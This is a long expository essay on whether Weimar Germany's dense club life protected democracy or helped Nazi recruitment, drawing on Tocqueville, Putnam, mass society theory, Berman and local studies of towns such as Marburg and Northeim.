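# Dense associational life as a vehicle for anti-democratic mobilization

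## Why associations were thought to protect democracy

Associational life is the part of social life that people organize for themselves in clubs, choirs, veterans' leagues, farmers' unions and similar groups. Since the nineteenth century, many political thinkers have held that democracy is safer where associational life is dense. They argue that people who run their own clubs learn to cooperate, and that organized citizens can resist a government that oversteps its powers. Germany between the two world wars is hard to reconcile with this view, because Germans joined associations in great numbers and their democracy still gave way to Adolf Hitler's dictatorship in 1933.

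Germans were well known at the time for their fondness for clubs. Sheri Berman's *Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic* (1997) recounts that people spoke of *Vereinsmeierei*, roughly a mania for associations, and joked that any three Germans who met would draw up by-laws and found a club. The habit grew stronger after the First World War. Between the wars, membership of the main singers' associations tripled to 1.2 million and the German gymnasts' association grew by half, according to *Bowling for Fascism* (Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth 2017). These clubs may have been too weak a defense against economic collapse and political intrigue. They may also have helped the movement that destroyed the republic, which would be a much more serious problem for anyone who hopes to protect democracy by rebuilding associations.

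### Basic terms

An association is a voluntary organization with members and regular activities. Civil society is all the associations between the household and the state. Some writers include political parties, but Berman keeps them separate because she wants to know how parties and clubs affected each other.

Association density is the number of associations per 1,000 inhabitants, so a town of 20,000 people with 60 clubs has a density of 3. Researchers can calculate it even for towns whose club members died long ago. But it doesn't measure how many people belonged to each club, how often they met or what they did there. The German sociologist Max Weber, whom Berman quotes, warned that the number of associations does not always match their importance. He doubted in particular that choirs made active citizens, because he thought a man who sings of powerful feelings every day without ever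 acting on them easily becomes a good citizen only in a passive sense.

Social capital is a broader idea. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), a book on the decline of American community life, the political scientist Robert Putnam defined it as social networks and the norms of reciprocity and trustworthiness that arise from them. Reciprocity can be specific, as when one neighbor returns another's favor, or generalized, as when people help without expecting anything back from the person they help because they trust that somebody else will help them later. Putnam thought generalized reciprocity was more valuable because people who can rely on it don't have to balance every exchange immediately. Many studies measure social capital by counting associations, which captures networks better than trust.

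Putnam also distinguished bonding from bridging social capital. Bonding associations bring together people who are alike, as an ethnic fraternal society or a fashionable country club does. Bridging associations bring together people from different groups; Putnam's examples include the American civil rights movement and ecumenical religious organizations. The difference is one of degree, and an association can do both, as when a black church in the United States bonds people of one race and religion while bridging social classes. Putnam expected bonding ties to harm outsiders more often, because strong loyalty within a group can come with hostility to those outside it. But having more ties of one kind does not mean having fewer of the other. In the interview *Bowling with Robert Putnam* (The American Interest, 2008), he pointed out that white Americans with more white friends also have more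 black friends.

### From Tocqueville to Putnam

The classic argument for associations comes from *Democracy in America* by Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831. He argued that in an aristocratic society, a few nobles are rich and powerful enough to stand up to a king, and each heads a permanent following of dependents. Equality removes these nobles and leaves citizens who are independent of one another but individually too weak to do much against a despot or a majority that abuses its power. To resist, they must learn to form associations, which take over the nobles' role.

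Tocqueville did not think the state could do the work of associations. If officials took it over, people would lose the habit of acting together and depend more on officials, and this dependence and the growth of government would reinforce each other. He also thought that political and non-political associations supported one another, since people who cooperate in small matters find it easier to cooperate in large ones. He called political associations "large free schools" because joining one costs less than investing in a business, so many people first learn there how a large body keeps order and pursues a common aim.

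Putnam revived the argument in *Making Democracy Work* (1993), a study of regional government in Italy, and most researchers now discuss it in the form he gave it. He argued that associations have internal effects on their members, who acquire habits of cooperation, solidarity and public spirit. They also have external effects on politics, because a dense network of associations lets citizens work out what they want, combine their demands and press them on those who govern. As Berman notes, Putnam thought that even a club with no political purpose, such as a choral society or a bird-watching club, would have these effects, so long as its members met more or less as equals and did not depend on a boss or patron.

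Sociologists also argued that overlapping memberships soften political disputes, an idea that Mennell (2017), in *The Social Bases of Democracy Revisited*, traces to Georg Simmel and Lewis Coser. Someone who sings in a choir with political opponents has a reason to keep disputes with them within bounds. This works only where memberships cut across political and social lines, so the argument supports bridging associations more than associations in general.

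The internal effects also need not favor democracy, since a treasurer who has learned to keep accounts and fill a hall can do so for any cause. Putnam came to accept this. In the 2008 interview he said he had originally adopted the sociologist James Coleman's idea that social capital has good consequences by definition, but later saw that this was a logical mistake. If harmful networks do not count as social capital, the claim that social capital is good for society is true by definition and cannot be tested against evidence. In *Bowling Alone* he wrote that Timothy McVeigh could not have bombed the federal building in Oklahoma City without a network of friends bound by reciprocity.

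Tocqueville saw the danger in his first volume. Freedom of association brings some nations great benefits, he wrote, but others may pervert it, and "the element of life may be changed into an element of destruction." He thought most Europeans formed associations to fight, put them under a handful of leaders and obeyed those leaders like soldiers. Members gave up their own judgment to a body that was often more tyrannical than the government it attacked. Americans, in his view, formed associations to persuade and kept their independence within them.

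He attributed the contrast to circumstances. Americans had inherited the right to associate from England and were used to it. Their parties differed little enough that each could hope to win over the other's supporters, whereas some European parties were so far from the majority that they had no hope of persuading it and strong reason to fight. He suggested that the most important safeguard might be universal suffrage, because after a vote no minority could claim to speak for the nation. The Weimar Republic is a counterexample, since it had universal suffrage and the Nazis still claimed to speak for the nation.

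Tocqueville was more hopeful in his second volume, where he argued that political associations might disturb a country at a given moment but still make it calmer in the long run, because people learn to handle a dangerous freedom by using it. He still doubted that any country would be wise to leave freedom of association unlimited. Tocqueville, whom later defenders of civil society cite most often, therefore thought associations were necessary to a free democratic people but safe only under certain political conditions.

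### The theory of mass society

After the Second World War, a group of scholars tried to explain why democracies had collapsed in Europe. They concluded that people had lost the groups that once stood between the individual and the state. Their account became known as the theory of mass society.

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt set out one version of this argument in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). According to Utrecht University's summary (2022), she saw loneliness, or social disintegration, as the main ingredient of totalitarian movements. As the nation-state and the class system declined, people shared fewer interests and came to feel rootless and unnecessary. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Loneliness and Expansive Writing* quotes her definition of such movements as "mass organizations of atomized, isolated, individuals". In her account, membership in a class had kept this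 isolation in check. Class membership is broader than club membership, so counting clubs tests her theory only indirectly.

The claim is also hard to test. Arendt argued in a later chapter, *Ideology and Terror*, that totalitarian governments themselves turned classes into masses once they were in power. On this account, isolation was a result of the dictatorship as well as a cause of it, so evidence that people were isolated under Hitler does little to explain how he came to power. Testing the claim therefore requires evidence from before 1933.

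The American sociologist William Kornhauser gave the theory a more systematic form in *The Politics of Mass Society* (1959). By a mass society he did not mean a large one, or one dominated by the lower classes. He meant, as Mennell explains, a society in which large numbers of people do not belong to any broad social grouping. He then asked how easily ordinary people could put pressure on elites, which he called the accessibility of elites, and how easily elites could mobilize ordinary people, which he called the availability of non-elites. Combining the two gave him four types of society:

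| | People hard to mobilize | People easy to mobilize |
|---|---|---|
| **Elites hard to reach** | Communal society | Totalitarian society |
| **Elites easy to reach** | Pluralist society | Mass society |

Liberal democracy is a pluralist system in which citizens can influence their leaders but are hard to manipulate because they have ties to independent groups. If those groups decay, the political system remains open but becomes vulnerable to anyone who can stir up a crowd, and the resulting mass society may become totalitarian. According to the publisher's abstract of Kornhauser's *The Politics of Mass Society*, the people most available to mass movements are in the parts of society with the fewest ties to the social order.

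Kornhauser also described what starts the decay. One cause was the sudden introduction of popular rule in a country used to autocracy, and Mennell gives the Weimar Republic as a classic example. Another was rapid urbanization, when people left the land faster than new associations could form to take them in. Rapid industrialization did similar damage where workers had few organizations of their own and the authorities suppressed new unions.

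Germany was the model case for mass society theory. In *The Theory of Mass Society*, the sociologist Edward Shils wrote that the theory's forerunners saw Germans under Weimar as people left alone and helpless by capitalism and city life, who fled to an all-absorbing party. Berman, who rejects this account of Germany, notes that the theory had gone out of fashion by the late 1960s, partly because the evidence did not support it. The belief that associations protect democracy survived, and Putnam made it prominent again.

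### What would count against these theories

Putnam wanted to know why some democratic governments work better than others, while the mass-society theorists Arendt and Kornhauser wanted to know why some democracies turn into dictatorships. Both arguments imply that, other things being equal, anti-democratic movements should have more difficulty growing in places with more associations. They also imply that these movements should recruit mainly people who belong to few other groups.

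Comparing towns within one country is a better way to test whether associations protect democracy than looking at whole countries. The collapse of one country with many clubs would not refute the theories, since a war, a depression or a bad constitution might overwhelm a real protective effect. A high number of clubs in today's democracies would not confirm the theories either, because democratic governments let people form clubs and dictators often do not. If an anti-democratic movement did equally well in otherwise similar towns with many or few clubs, that would suggest that clubs gave no protection. If it recruited faster where there were more clubs, and its early members were active joiners with friends throughout their towns' clubs, the effect would be the opposite of what the theories predict.

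A defender could still reply that these were the wrong kind of clubs. Putnam could say that they were bonding associations, or that their leaders ran them from above. Kornhauser, who had asked for "a multiplicity of independent and often conflicting forms of association", could say that German clubs were too alike, or too closely tied to one class or party. This reply is fair but testable, and it would be much weaker if bridging associations also helped the movement.

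### The Weimar Republic and the Nazi Party

The Weimar Republic was the parliamentary democracy that replaced the German Empire after its collapse in November 1918. Its constitution guaranteed equality before the law and freedom of speech, assembly and religion. The Nazi Party began in January 1919 as the German Workers' Party, a small antisemitic group that rejected the new democracy. It had about 55,000 members by November 1923, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler and the Nazi Rise to Power, 1918–1933*. That month Hitler tried and failed to seize power in Bavaria by force, and the Bavarian authorities banned the party.

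The authorities lifted the ban on the Nazi Party in early 1925. Hitler, just out of prison, had decided to compete in elections and destroy the republic from within, and the party rebuilt its local organization across Germany. For several years this brought few votes. Then the Great Depression reached Germany in late 1929, and in March 1930 the governing coalition fell apart over unemployment insurance. From then on chancellors governed without a majority in parliament, relying on President Paul von Hindenburg's power to issue emergency decrees. The election results come from the German Bundestag's *Reichstagswahlergebnisse und Mandate in der Weimarer Republik*, a table of results for the period.

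| Parliamentary election | Nazi share of the vote | Nazi seats |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 of 491 |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 of 577 |
| July 1932 | 37.4% | 230 of 608 |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 of 584 |
| March 1933 | 43.9% | 288 of 647 |

Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on January 30, 1933, between the last two of these elections. After an arson attack on the parliament building in late February, the government suspended civil liberties and arrested most of the Communist leaders. The March vote therefore took place under repressive conditions, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Interactive Map*, and is a poor measure of what Germans would have chosen freely. Even so, the Nazis fell short of a majority on their own. On March 23 parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler make laws without parliament, and in July the Nazi Party became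 the only legal party.

### Members, votes and the end of democracy

Accounts of these years often conflate the movement's growth, the votes it won, and democratic breakdown, in which a government that citizens cannot vote out replaces an elected, removable one. In Germany the three did not coincide. In 1928 the Nazi Party had about 100,000 members, nearly twice as many as in 1923, yet it won only 2.6 percent of that year's vote. In November 1932 it lost more than four percentage points, and many observers thought its collapse had begun, but Hitler became chancellor less than three months later.

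Hitler owed his appointment to a few men around Hindenburg, above all the former chancellor Franz von Papen, who thought they could use the Nazis' popularity and keep Hitler under control. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum attributes both how and when Hitler took office to these men's decisions. Satyanath and colleagues stress the years of organizing that came first. The party had a devoted mass membership long before it did well in elections, and those members paid dues, campaigned and tried to win over their friends and families. The party's size then gave it influence in the bargaining after 1930. The two accounts are compatible, because the Nazis could not have taken office alone with 33 percent of the vote, and Papen would have had little reason to bargain with Hitler if his party had polled only 2.6 percent.

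Associations could have affected the Nazi Party's recruitment, its election results and the end of the republic in different ways. Party members could easily meet people at a gymnastics club and talk them into joining the party, and those recruits could then help it win votes. Club life had much less to do with Papen's advice to Hindenburg in January 1933. Evidence that clubs helped the party recruit is therefore evidence about the movement's growth. Connecting clubs to the end of the republic requires further evidence about elections and the decisions of those in office.

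## How associations could carry an anti-democratic movement: the theory

Most Weimar associations, which included gymnastics clubs, choirs and rabbit breeders' societies, supported no particular party. If they helped the Nazis, they mostly did so through ordinary club activities, such as bringing people together every week and teaching some of them to run a meeting. Scholars have described five ways this could happen: contact, vouching, a supply of organizers and resources, takeover from within, and segregation. More than one of these would make a party grow faster in towns with many clubs, so distinguishing them requires evidence specific to each.

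### Contact and vouching

A member of a small party who also belongs to a gymnastics club might meet thirty people outside the party every week, in a setting where it is easy to talk. If a few of them join the party, they can recruit in their other clubs in the same way. Nazi organizers worked on this principle. Satyanath and colleagues recount that Bernhard Rust, the party's regional leader in Hannover, thought personal canvassing was its most effective weapon and wanted branch leaders to study each member's relatives and colleagues and assign canvassing tasks accordingly. Berman, in *Revisiting “Civil Society and the Collapse of the Weimar Republic”*, describes how the Nazis also used members with wide social networks to find out what particular groups feared, and then tailored their appeals.

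If clubs help a party grow by putting its members in contact with other people, they should do little for a party that has no members in them. Each existing party member should bring in more recruits in a town with many clubs than in a town with few. The effect should also be strongest while the party is small, because most people will then meet a party member only through a club, a workplace or family. Once the party is prominent in the newspapers and on the streets, people will hear of it without that contact. Satyanath and colleagues report both patterns for the Nazi Party.

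Extreme parties usually have a bad reputation, which respected people can offset by vouching for them. The sociologist Theodore Abel collected the life story of one man who had thought of the Nazis as a group of criminals. His opinion changed completely when he learned that a calm, quiet colleague whom he greatly respected was one of their local leaders. He told this story after the Nazis had taken power, when it was safe to praise them, but it shows how vouching is supposed to work. The colleague's reputation made the party look decent without any new argument for its program.

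If clubs helped a party recruit only by bringing people into contact, an obscure newcomer would recruit as well as the chairman, provided he talked to as many people. If vouching also matters, the chairman should do much better, and people should join in bursts after somebody they respect has joined. A doctor's or teacher's good word may greatly help a party that people regard as a gang of thugs, but it does little for one that everyone already considers respectable.

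### Organizers, halls and money

A new party needs the skills that people learn as club officers. The Nazi Party had local chapters in more than 1,000 places, and their leaders recruited members, collected dues and put on social and cultural events. Club secretaries do much of the same work, so a town with many clubs has many people with experience of it. Berman calls Weimar's associations a training ground for future Nazi cadres and argues that the party found its most important organizers among middle-class club activists who had few ties to the established parties. A movement could also use clubs' halls, money and mailing lists to reach an existing audience instead of building its own.

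This mechanism also fills a gap in the theory of mass society. In an interview with Jonathan Gordon-Farleigh, *The Civic Foundations of Fascism* (2024), the sociologist Dylan Riley points out that Arendt and the writers who followed her never explained how isolated people could form a mass party. Lonely people might well cheer for a leader, but they are less likely to have the habits needed to run a branch with officers and weekly meetings.

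If clubs supplied organizers, the people who founded party branches should usually have held office in a club beforehand, and branches should appear sooner where club officers were common. A club with a treasurer and its own hall should supply more organizers than a larger but looser circle of friends. If most founders had no record in any club, the mechanism would explain little.

### Takeover from within

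Members of a movement can also join an association, win its offices and use its name. The clearest German example is the Reichslandbund, a farmers' organization with 5.6 million members by the end of the 1920s. The Nazis had largely ignored the countryside until then, and the vaguely socialist parts of their program, such as expropriating land, put farmers off. Berman recounts that the party removed many of these points in 1928. In a November 1930 instruction sheet, the party ordered its agricultural staff to place a representative on every farm and in every village, cooperative and rural riding club.

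R. Walther Darré, who directed the party's agricultural policy, wanted to capture the league by "conquering one position after another from within." His staff first placed supporters in its lower ranks and then targeted the leadership. The party's successes in local elections in 1931 let Darré press harder, and soon a Nazi was one of the league's four presidents. In 1932 the league endorsed the party. Darré then removed the remaining non-Nazis from every influential post.

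Even here the infiltrators had help from members, many of whom were disgusted with the league's indecision and had begun to see the Nazis as a possible champion before Darré's people reached the top. Some historians of other German associations argue that Nazi activists deliberately entered clubs to undermine them from within, a tactic Germans call *Unterwanderung*. Others argue that chairmen and other local leaders came to believe in Nazism and brought their members along. Dated membership records could help settle this, because an infiltrator would have joined the party before taking club office, and a converted chairman afterwards. Satyanath and colleagues also mention scholars who think that clubs were growing weaker after 1930 and that this made it possible for the Nazis to enter them. If they are right, membership should have fallen before the party moved in, and part of the theory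 of mass society would still hold.

Unlike the other mechanisms, takeover may be harder where there is a dense field of small associations, even if recruiting is easier there. A movement that wants to capture farmers would rather find one national league with a few powerful offices than a thousand independent clubs, each with its own committee.

### Segregation

Segregation weakens the society around a movement, whereas the other four mechanisms help the movement directly. In Germany, socialists, Catholics and middle-class Protestants each had their own choirs and bird-watching clubs, so even someone who joined many clubs might spend every evening with people of his own camp. Berman borrows a historian's phrase for the result, "ferociously jealous 'small republics'". Such clubs cannot soften disputes the way overlapping memberships are supposed to, and their members rarely hear anyone correct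 what their friends say about the other camps.

In a present-day version of the theory, the sociologist Alejandro Portes (2021) argues in *Bowling with Trump* that supporters of Donald Trump picked up false stories from social media and then confirmed them for one another in churches, coffee shops and Tea Party meetings, where they had no other point of reference. He calls this a hypothesis, and his evidence is thin. He noticed that sociologists who studied conservative small towns had done nearly all their interviews in groups, and that the Cuban-Americans he spoke to in Miami lived in close-knit networks. We can't learn from either observation what similar people outside such groups believed.

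To support the claim that segregated clubs increased hostility, researchers would need to show that few people belonged to clubs in more than one camp, and that those who did were less hostile to their opponents. Even then, the hostility might have come first, since people who already hate each other will choose separate clubs. German camps were hostile to each other long before the Weimar Republic. In the late nineteenth century, Chancellor Otto von Bismarck branded socialists and Catholics enemies of the empire.

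Segregation can also hinder recruitment. A Nazi in a Protestant gymnastics club would meet few Catholics or socialist workers, so the party should have grown quickly within some camps but struggled to spread beyond them. Workers and Catholics, whose parties had close ties to a wide range of clubs, were less likely than other groups to vote for the Nazis. Berman attributes this largely to those ties, but she holds both parties indirectly responsible for the republic's collapse because they helped to divide German society. The same clubs could thus protect their members from Nazism while leaving fewer people able to defend the republic together.

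### An illustration with two towns

A democratic party can use club meetings to find recruits, treasurers and a hall just as an anti-democratic one can, so a high density of associations does not by itself favor either.

Two towns have 10,000 inhabitants each and differ only in their number of clubs. One has 20 clubs, a density of 2 per 1,000 inhabitants, and the other has 40, a density of 4. In both towns, a democratic and an anti-democratic movement compete for members, and each wins 60 recruits a year through rallies, newspapers and workplaces. Any recruits they win through clubs are in addition to these 60.

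| Illustration: total recruits | Town with 20 clubs | Town with 40 clubs |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal use of clubs** (after one year) | 80 democratic, 80 anti-democratic | 100 democratic, 100 anti-democratic |
| **Anti-democrats use clubs better** (after one year) | 80 democratic, 120 anti-democratic | 100 democratic, 180 anti-democratic |
| **Anti-democrats use clubs earlier** (after two years) | 140 democratic, 160 anti-democratic | 160 democratic, 200 anti-democratic |

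If both movements use the clubs equally, each wins one recruit per club. People in the denser town are more active in politics, but neither side gains on the other. If the anti-democrats win three recruits per club and the democrats still win one, the anti-democrats lead by 1.5 to 1 in the town with few clubs and by 1.8 to 1 in the town with many. Timing has a similar effect. If both movements win one recruit per club each year but the anti-democrats enter the clubs a year earlier, their lead after two years is about 1.14 to 1 in the town with few clubs and 1.25 to 1 in the town with many. If the democrats had either advantage instead, density would help them by the same amount.

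The result depends partly on recruits from outside the clubs. Without them, a movement three times as good at using clubs would lead by 3 to 1 in both towns, and a higher density would widen the gap in numbers but not change the ratio. Numbers alone can matter, however, to a movement willing to use force. The Versailles treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men. By 1932 the Nazis' paramilitary force, the SA, had grown so large that an army war game indicated it had a good chance of winning a civil war, according to Satyanath and colleagues. If clubs had doubled the size of every party, the parties' relative strength would have stayed the same, but the SA would still have become more dangerous.

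In Weimar Germany, the Nazi Party probably made more use of clubs than its established rivals did. It was small and had a bad name, so it had more to gain from meeting people through clubs and having fellow members vouch for it. The middle-class parties had also never built strong local organizations or close ties to their voters' clubs. A researcher who wants to know whether clubs changed the balance between parties has to compare several of them, because Nazi membership would also be linked to clubs if clubs had helped every party equally.

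### Good and bad civil society

Political theorists asked instead whether associations are good for democracy whatever their members believe. Portes and Patricia Landolt complained in *The American Prospect* that by the mid-1990s the popular view portrayed social capital as wholly beneficial. The political scientist Margaret Levi named what that view left out in the title of her review, *Social and Unsocial Capital* (1996), which discussed Putnam's book on Italy. She objected that trust within a group can go together with distrust of everyone else, and she thought Putnam had neglected the part governments play in making strangers trust one another.

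Simone Chambers and Jeffrey Kopstein went further in a 2001 essay on "bad civil society", meaning groups that spread hatred and bigotry. Members of a racist group may learn to trust one another, cooperate and even make sacrifices, the habits that associations are supposed to teach. Chambers and Kopstein called this particularist civility because it extends only to fellow members, whereas democratic civility extends to all citizens. They returned to their warning in *Revisiting ‘Bad Civil Society’* (2021).

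In *The Nature and Logic of Bad Social Capital* (2008), Mark Warren, another political theorist, argued that social capital turns bad when a group can shift harm onto outsiders who lack the power to resist. Bribery is a simple case, because it requires trust between the official and the businessman and harms the public. Where outsiders have votes, courts and organizations, they can punish such behavior. Warren's account therefore explains why the same kind of network may be harmless in one country and destructive in another. It works less well for a movement that intends to take those votes and courts away.

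Nancy Rosenblum defends illiberal groups, within limits. In *Membership and Morals* (1998), she rejected what she called the logic of congruence, the idea that government should make the internal life of associations reflect democratic values. American law has sometimes done this, as when it required the Jaycees, an all-male civic organization, to admit women as full members. In *Thoughts on Uncivil Civil Society 2021*, Rosenblum (2021) repeats her case that freedom of association has value in itself. Even an undemocratic group can give its members fellowship, purpose and self-respect. She relies on what she calls shifting involvements, in which people join one group, quarrel, leave and join another, and so come to know different ways of living.

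Rosenblum makes an exception for armed militias and hate groups, which she calls "greedy institutions", a term from Lewis Coser, because they hold their members so tightly that the members experience little else. A person who leaves such a group loses status and friends, so people leave more readily when another association is willing to take them in. Her remedy therefore depends on a society with many open associations, and she concedes that it fails where associations are closed or merely reproduce political divisions. Germans whose clubs all belonged to one camp had few chances to shift their involvements in this way.

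These theories are also hard to apply to Germany. Chambers and Kopstein worry about groups with hateful aims, and Rosenblum about groups that shut their members in, but contact and vouching can happen in groups of neither kind. A Nazi can meet forty new people through a friendly choir whose members come and go as they please, and banning or reforming the worst groups would not affect that choir.

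Putnam answered that the danger lies mainly in bonding groups. Position Papers' *Putnam's vital insights on social capital* quotes his phrase that a society with only bonding social capital would look like "Belfast or Bosnia", divided into hostile camps. His answer fits segregation well, because bridging clubs would give people friends on the other side, but it fits contact badly, because a recruiter who has already persuaded his own circle needs access to other circles, which bridging clubs would give him.

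### Is the claim true by definition?

Riley rejects dividing civil society into good and bad parts. In his interview with Gordon-Farleigh, he reduces the resulting theory to "You get democratic organisations when you have democratic organisations". If a club counts as good only because it supported democracy, the theory is circular, the same flaw that Putnam came to see in Coleman's idea of social capital.

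Some writers define civil society in a way that presupposes its effect on democracy. An article on openDemocracy counts advocacy groups, think tanks and media outlets as part of civil society but leaves out hate groups that aim to destroy other people's right to participate. There may be good moral reasons for that choice, but it removes some of the cases that could prove the theory wrong. *Civil Society and the State* (2006), a handbook chapter by Chambers and Kopstein, avoids the problem by defining civil society as uncoerced associational life apart from the family and the state. This definition includes a fascist reading circle, whose effect on democracy researchers would then have to study.

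Riley's objection does not apply to every distinction between types of association. Suppose a historian classifies the clubs of a German town from their membership lists for 1925. She calls a club bridging if both workers and shopkeepers belonged to it, and bonding if nearly all its members came from one class. She then looks up who had joined the Nazi Party by 1933. Because her classification does not depend on who joined the party, the claim that bridging clubs protected their members from Nazi recruitment could turn out to be false.

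Since a club can bridge one division and not another, she also has to decide beforehand which division matters. The choice is especially awkward in the German case because the Nazis wanted a coalition across classes, and a club that mixed classes might have suited them. If the club's members later joined the party in large numbers, a defender of bridging associations could always point to another division the club had not bridged. That defense is fair if he named the division before seeing the result, but otherwise Riley's objection applies to him too.

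Riley also objects to the word "anti-democratic". Early fascists said they wanted a state that truly expressed the will of the people, and he describes fascism as a kind of authoritarian democracy whose main enemy was liberalism. He is right that a movement's speeches are a poor guide to whether it is anti-democratic. We can instead judge a movement by what it means to abolish, so a party that plans to end free elections is anti-democratic however often it invokes the people.

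### Rival predictions

The most optimistic prediction is that associations always protect democracy. Putnam came close to it when he wrote that a vigorous civil society strengthens democratic government. So did the political theorist Benjamin Barber, who held that a free country's liberties depend more on a vibrant civil society than on its formal institutions or markets (quoted in Jensen, *The Problem of Liberal Democratic Political Culture*).

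Others think associations are neutral, in one of two senses. The first is that density leaves the balance between movements unchanged, as in the two towns with equal use of clubs. The second is that associations have no political direction of their own and strengthen whichever side uses them better. New Left Review's *Contra Arendt* takes the second position, describing civil society as "a terrain of struggle" and denying that it can be an agent. Berman, too, calls associations a "politically neutral multiplier", but she expects their effect to depend on how strong political institutions are. Only the first sense gives a separate prediction about what happens when density rises.

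The political scientist Bernd Reiter thinks Berman misread Weimar's associations. In *Civil Society and Democracy* (2009), he looks instead at how diverse civil society is internally and at the quality of democratic representation. His approach thus combines the type of association with the political setting.

| Prediction | What one should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Always protective** | Anti-democratic movements grow more slowly where there are more associations | Faster growth in denser places that are otherwise similar |
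| **Always neutral** | Density helps all movements equally, or none of them | One movement gaining on its rivals because of density |
| **Dependent on the type of group** | Bonding groups help anti-democratic movements, while bridging groups hinder them or make no difference | The same effect from both types |
| **Dependent on the political setting** | Similar associations help such a movement under some political conditions and not under others | The same effect under strong and weak institutions |

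The last two predictions can both be true. For example, bonding clubs might do serious harm only where the government is weak. A study of one type of club under one kind of government could not detect this.

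## What local histories of Germany show

In a 1997 article on Germany, Sheri Berman made the best-known argument that the effect of associations depends on their political setting. She based it largely on the work of historians, some of whom had traced which clubs the Nazis in a single town belonged to. This local evidence supports some parts of her argument much better than others.

### Berman's argument

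Berman starts well before the Weimar Republic, in 1871, when the new German Empire let all men vote for a parliament that did not control the government. Turnout rose from 51 percent that year to 77 percent in 1887. But most parties outside the socialist and Catholic camps were loose circles of local notables who became active only at election time, and they did little to organize these voters. When a long economic slump set in during the late 1870s, people who wanted help from the state formed their own associations, with separate ones for industrialists, small businessmen and white-collar workers.

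In the decades before the First World War, the Navy League, the Pan-German League and similar organizations attracted middle-class people whom the liberal parties had neglected. These leagues encouraged ordinary members to join in discussions and decisions, and they promised to unite Germans of all classes. Berman points out that the leagues closely match Putnam's picture of a healthy association, in which members meet as equals. But many of them defined themselves against the existing parties and institutions, so their members became more active in public life without becoming more attached to parliament.

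She sees the same pattern after 1918. The liberal and conservative parties promised to become people's parties, open to every class, but they stayed divided and never built strong local branches. The great inflation of 1922–23 and the harsh stabilization that followed made each economic group more protective of its interests. Many middle-class voters came to see these parties as tools of big business. The two main liberal parties together won only about 15 percent of the vote in 1924, and by 1928 splinter parties were winning more votes than the traditional parties of the middle.

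Middle-class club life flourished in the same years. Peter Fritzsche's *Rehearsals for Fascism* (1990), one of Berman's main sources, describes clubs of gymnasts, singers, folklorists and churchgoers that recruited new members and held frequent meetings and tournaments. People praised the clubs for bringing together citizens whom politics divided. The mayor of Celle called the rifle club's summer festival a happy example of unity between townspeople and civil servants.

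The Stahlhelm, a league of war veterans, had between 500,000 and 600,000 members at its peak, by Berman's figures. They came from different classes and regions and from both liberal and conservative circles, and had a real say in how the league was run. At first the Stahlhelm worked with parties of the center-right and right. By the mid-1920s it had lost patience with them, and many members shifted their main political loyalty from their party to the league. Its 1927 manifesto demanded national unity, rearmament, more territory for Germany, and a decisive voice for its members in public life. After 1928 it lost ground because it appealed little to men too young to have fought in the war. The Nazis gained most from the nationalist feeling it had spread and the damage it had done to the older parties.

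According to Berman, the Nazi party turned around 1926 from urban workers toward the middle classes, farmers and nonvoters. It found frustrated club activists in these groups who knew how to organize, and used them to build local chapters that carried out orders from headquarters and kept it informed. Berman concludes that if German civil society had been weaker, the Nazis "would never have been able" to win over so many citizens or crush their opponents so quickly.

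The local histories mostly provide evidence about this last step. It is harder to show that weak parties drove people into clubs and that the clubs then weakened the parties further. Clubs grew during the same period in which parties weakened, but inflation could have damaged the parties even if the clubs had no effect on them. Club life may also have grown partly because the revolution of 1918 had brought workers the eight-hour day and the new constitution guaranteed freedom of association.

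In *Uncivil Civil Society*, her 2021 contribution to a forum on civil society's dark side, Berman was more cautious about the past. She wrote only that the Nazis would have found it harder to build their organization and coalition if civil society had been weaker and less segmented. Her practical advice also changed. In 1997 she doubted that more bird-watching and league bowling would help the United States unless its political institutions improved. By 2021 she was urging philanthropists to support groups that bring together Americans of different politics and backgrounds, though she still held that the political context decides what associations do.

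Her own German material shows a risk in this advice, because a new association that unites people across one division can deepen another. The Stahlhelm was fairly democratic internally and brought nationalists together across class and party lines, but it remained fiercely hostile to socialists.

### Marburg and Northeim

The most detailed evidence on Nazis as club members comes from Marburg, a university town in Hesse. In *Social Life, Local Politics, and Nazism*, Koshar (1986) reconstructed the ties between Nazi sympathizers and the town's voluntary groups. According to figures Berman quotes from his work, he identified at least 46 party members before the breakthrough election of September 1930, who held 73 memberships in other local organizations. For the end of January 1933, he found 200 adherents, 84 of them students, with 375 such memberships. One in four of Marburg's voluntary groups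 then had at least one party member.

Satyanath and colleagues also report Koshar's finding that people who joined the Nazi party in Marburg belonged to more clubs on average than people who did not. Kornhauser's theory of mass society predicts the opposite. The finding does not show that club life pushed people toward the Nazis in particular, because people who join any party may also tend to join clubs. Showing that would require the same counts for the town's Social Democrats and liberals.

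Emil Wissner, a salesman who was one of the Marburg recruits, had been active in two gymnastics clubs since 1904 and had belonged to a white-collar employees' association since 1921. He joined the Nazi Party in 1929 and then used his position in the clubs to recruit many new members for the party. Wissner had spent 25 years among the gymnasts before he became a Nazi, so nobody had planted him there. His case fits vouching by a trusted member better than takeover from within.

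Koshar thought that much of the party's appeal in Marburg spread through "the unplanned propaganda of daily social life", as people spoke well of it in shops, lecture rooms and fraternity houses and on soccer fields. He also thought that its election victories of 1930 and 1931 lasted because it was gaining influence in a wider range of organizations than had ever backed the middle-class parties. Even allowing for members Koshar could not trace, this claim has limits, because the party had known members in only one in four of Marburg's associations when Hitler took office.

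Two decades earlier, William Sheridan Allen had studied Northeim, a town of about 10,000 people in the Prussian province of Hanover, in *The Nazi Seizure of Power* (1965). Allen counted 161 clubs there, about 16 for every 1,000 inhabitants. Workers and middle-class people often had separate clubs even when they shared a hobby. The town's first Nazi was a well-liked bookseller, Wilhelm Spannaus, and some neighbors reasoned that a party he belonged to must be all right. But Allen gave more weight to the local Nazis' almost constant meetings and to the eagerness of many middle-class townspeople to see the local Social Democrats defeated.

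### Lower Saxony and rural Bavaria

Jeremy Noakes's *The Nazi Party in Lower Saxony, 1921–1933* (1971) covers the wider region around Northeim and describes recruitment from the party's side. Noakes is the source for Bernhard Rust's instructions to branch leaders on personal canvassing, and Satyanath and colleagues also cite him for the view that activists deliberately infiltrated clubs. Orders like Rust's are good evidence of what regional leaders wanted but weaker evidence of what happened in the branches, because a busy branch leader could ignore them.

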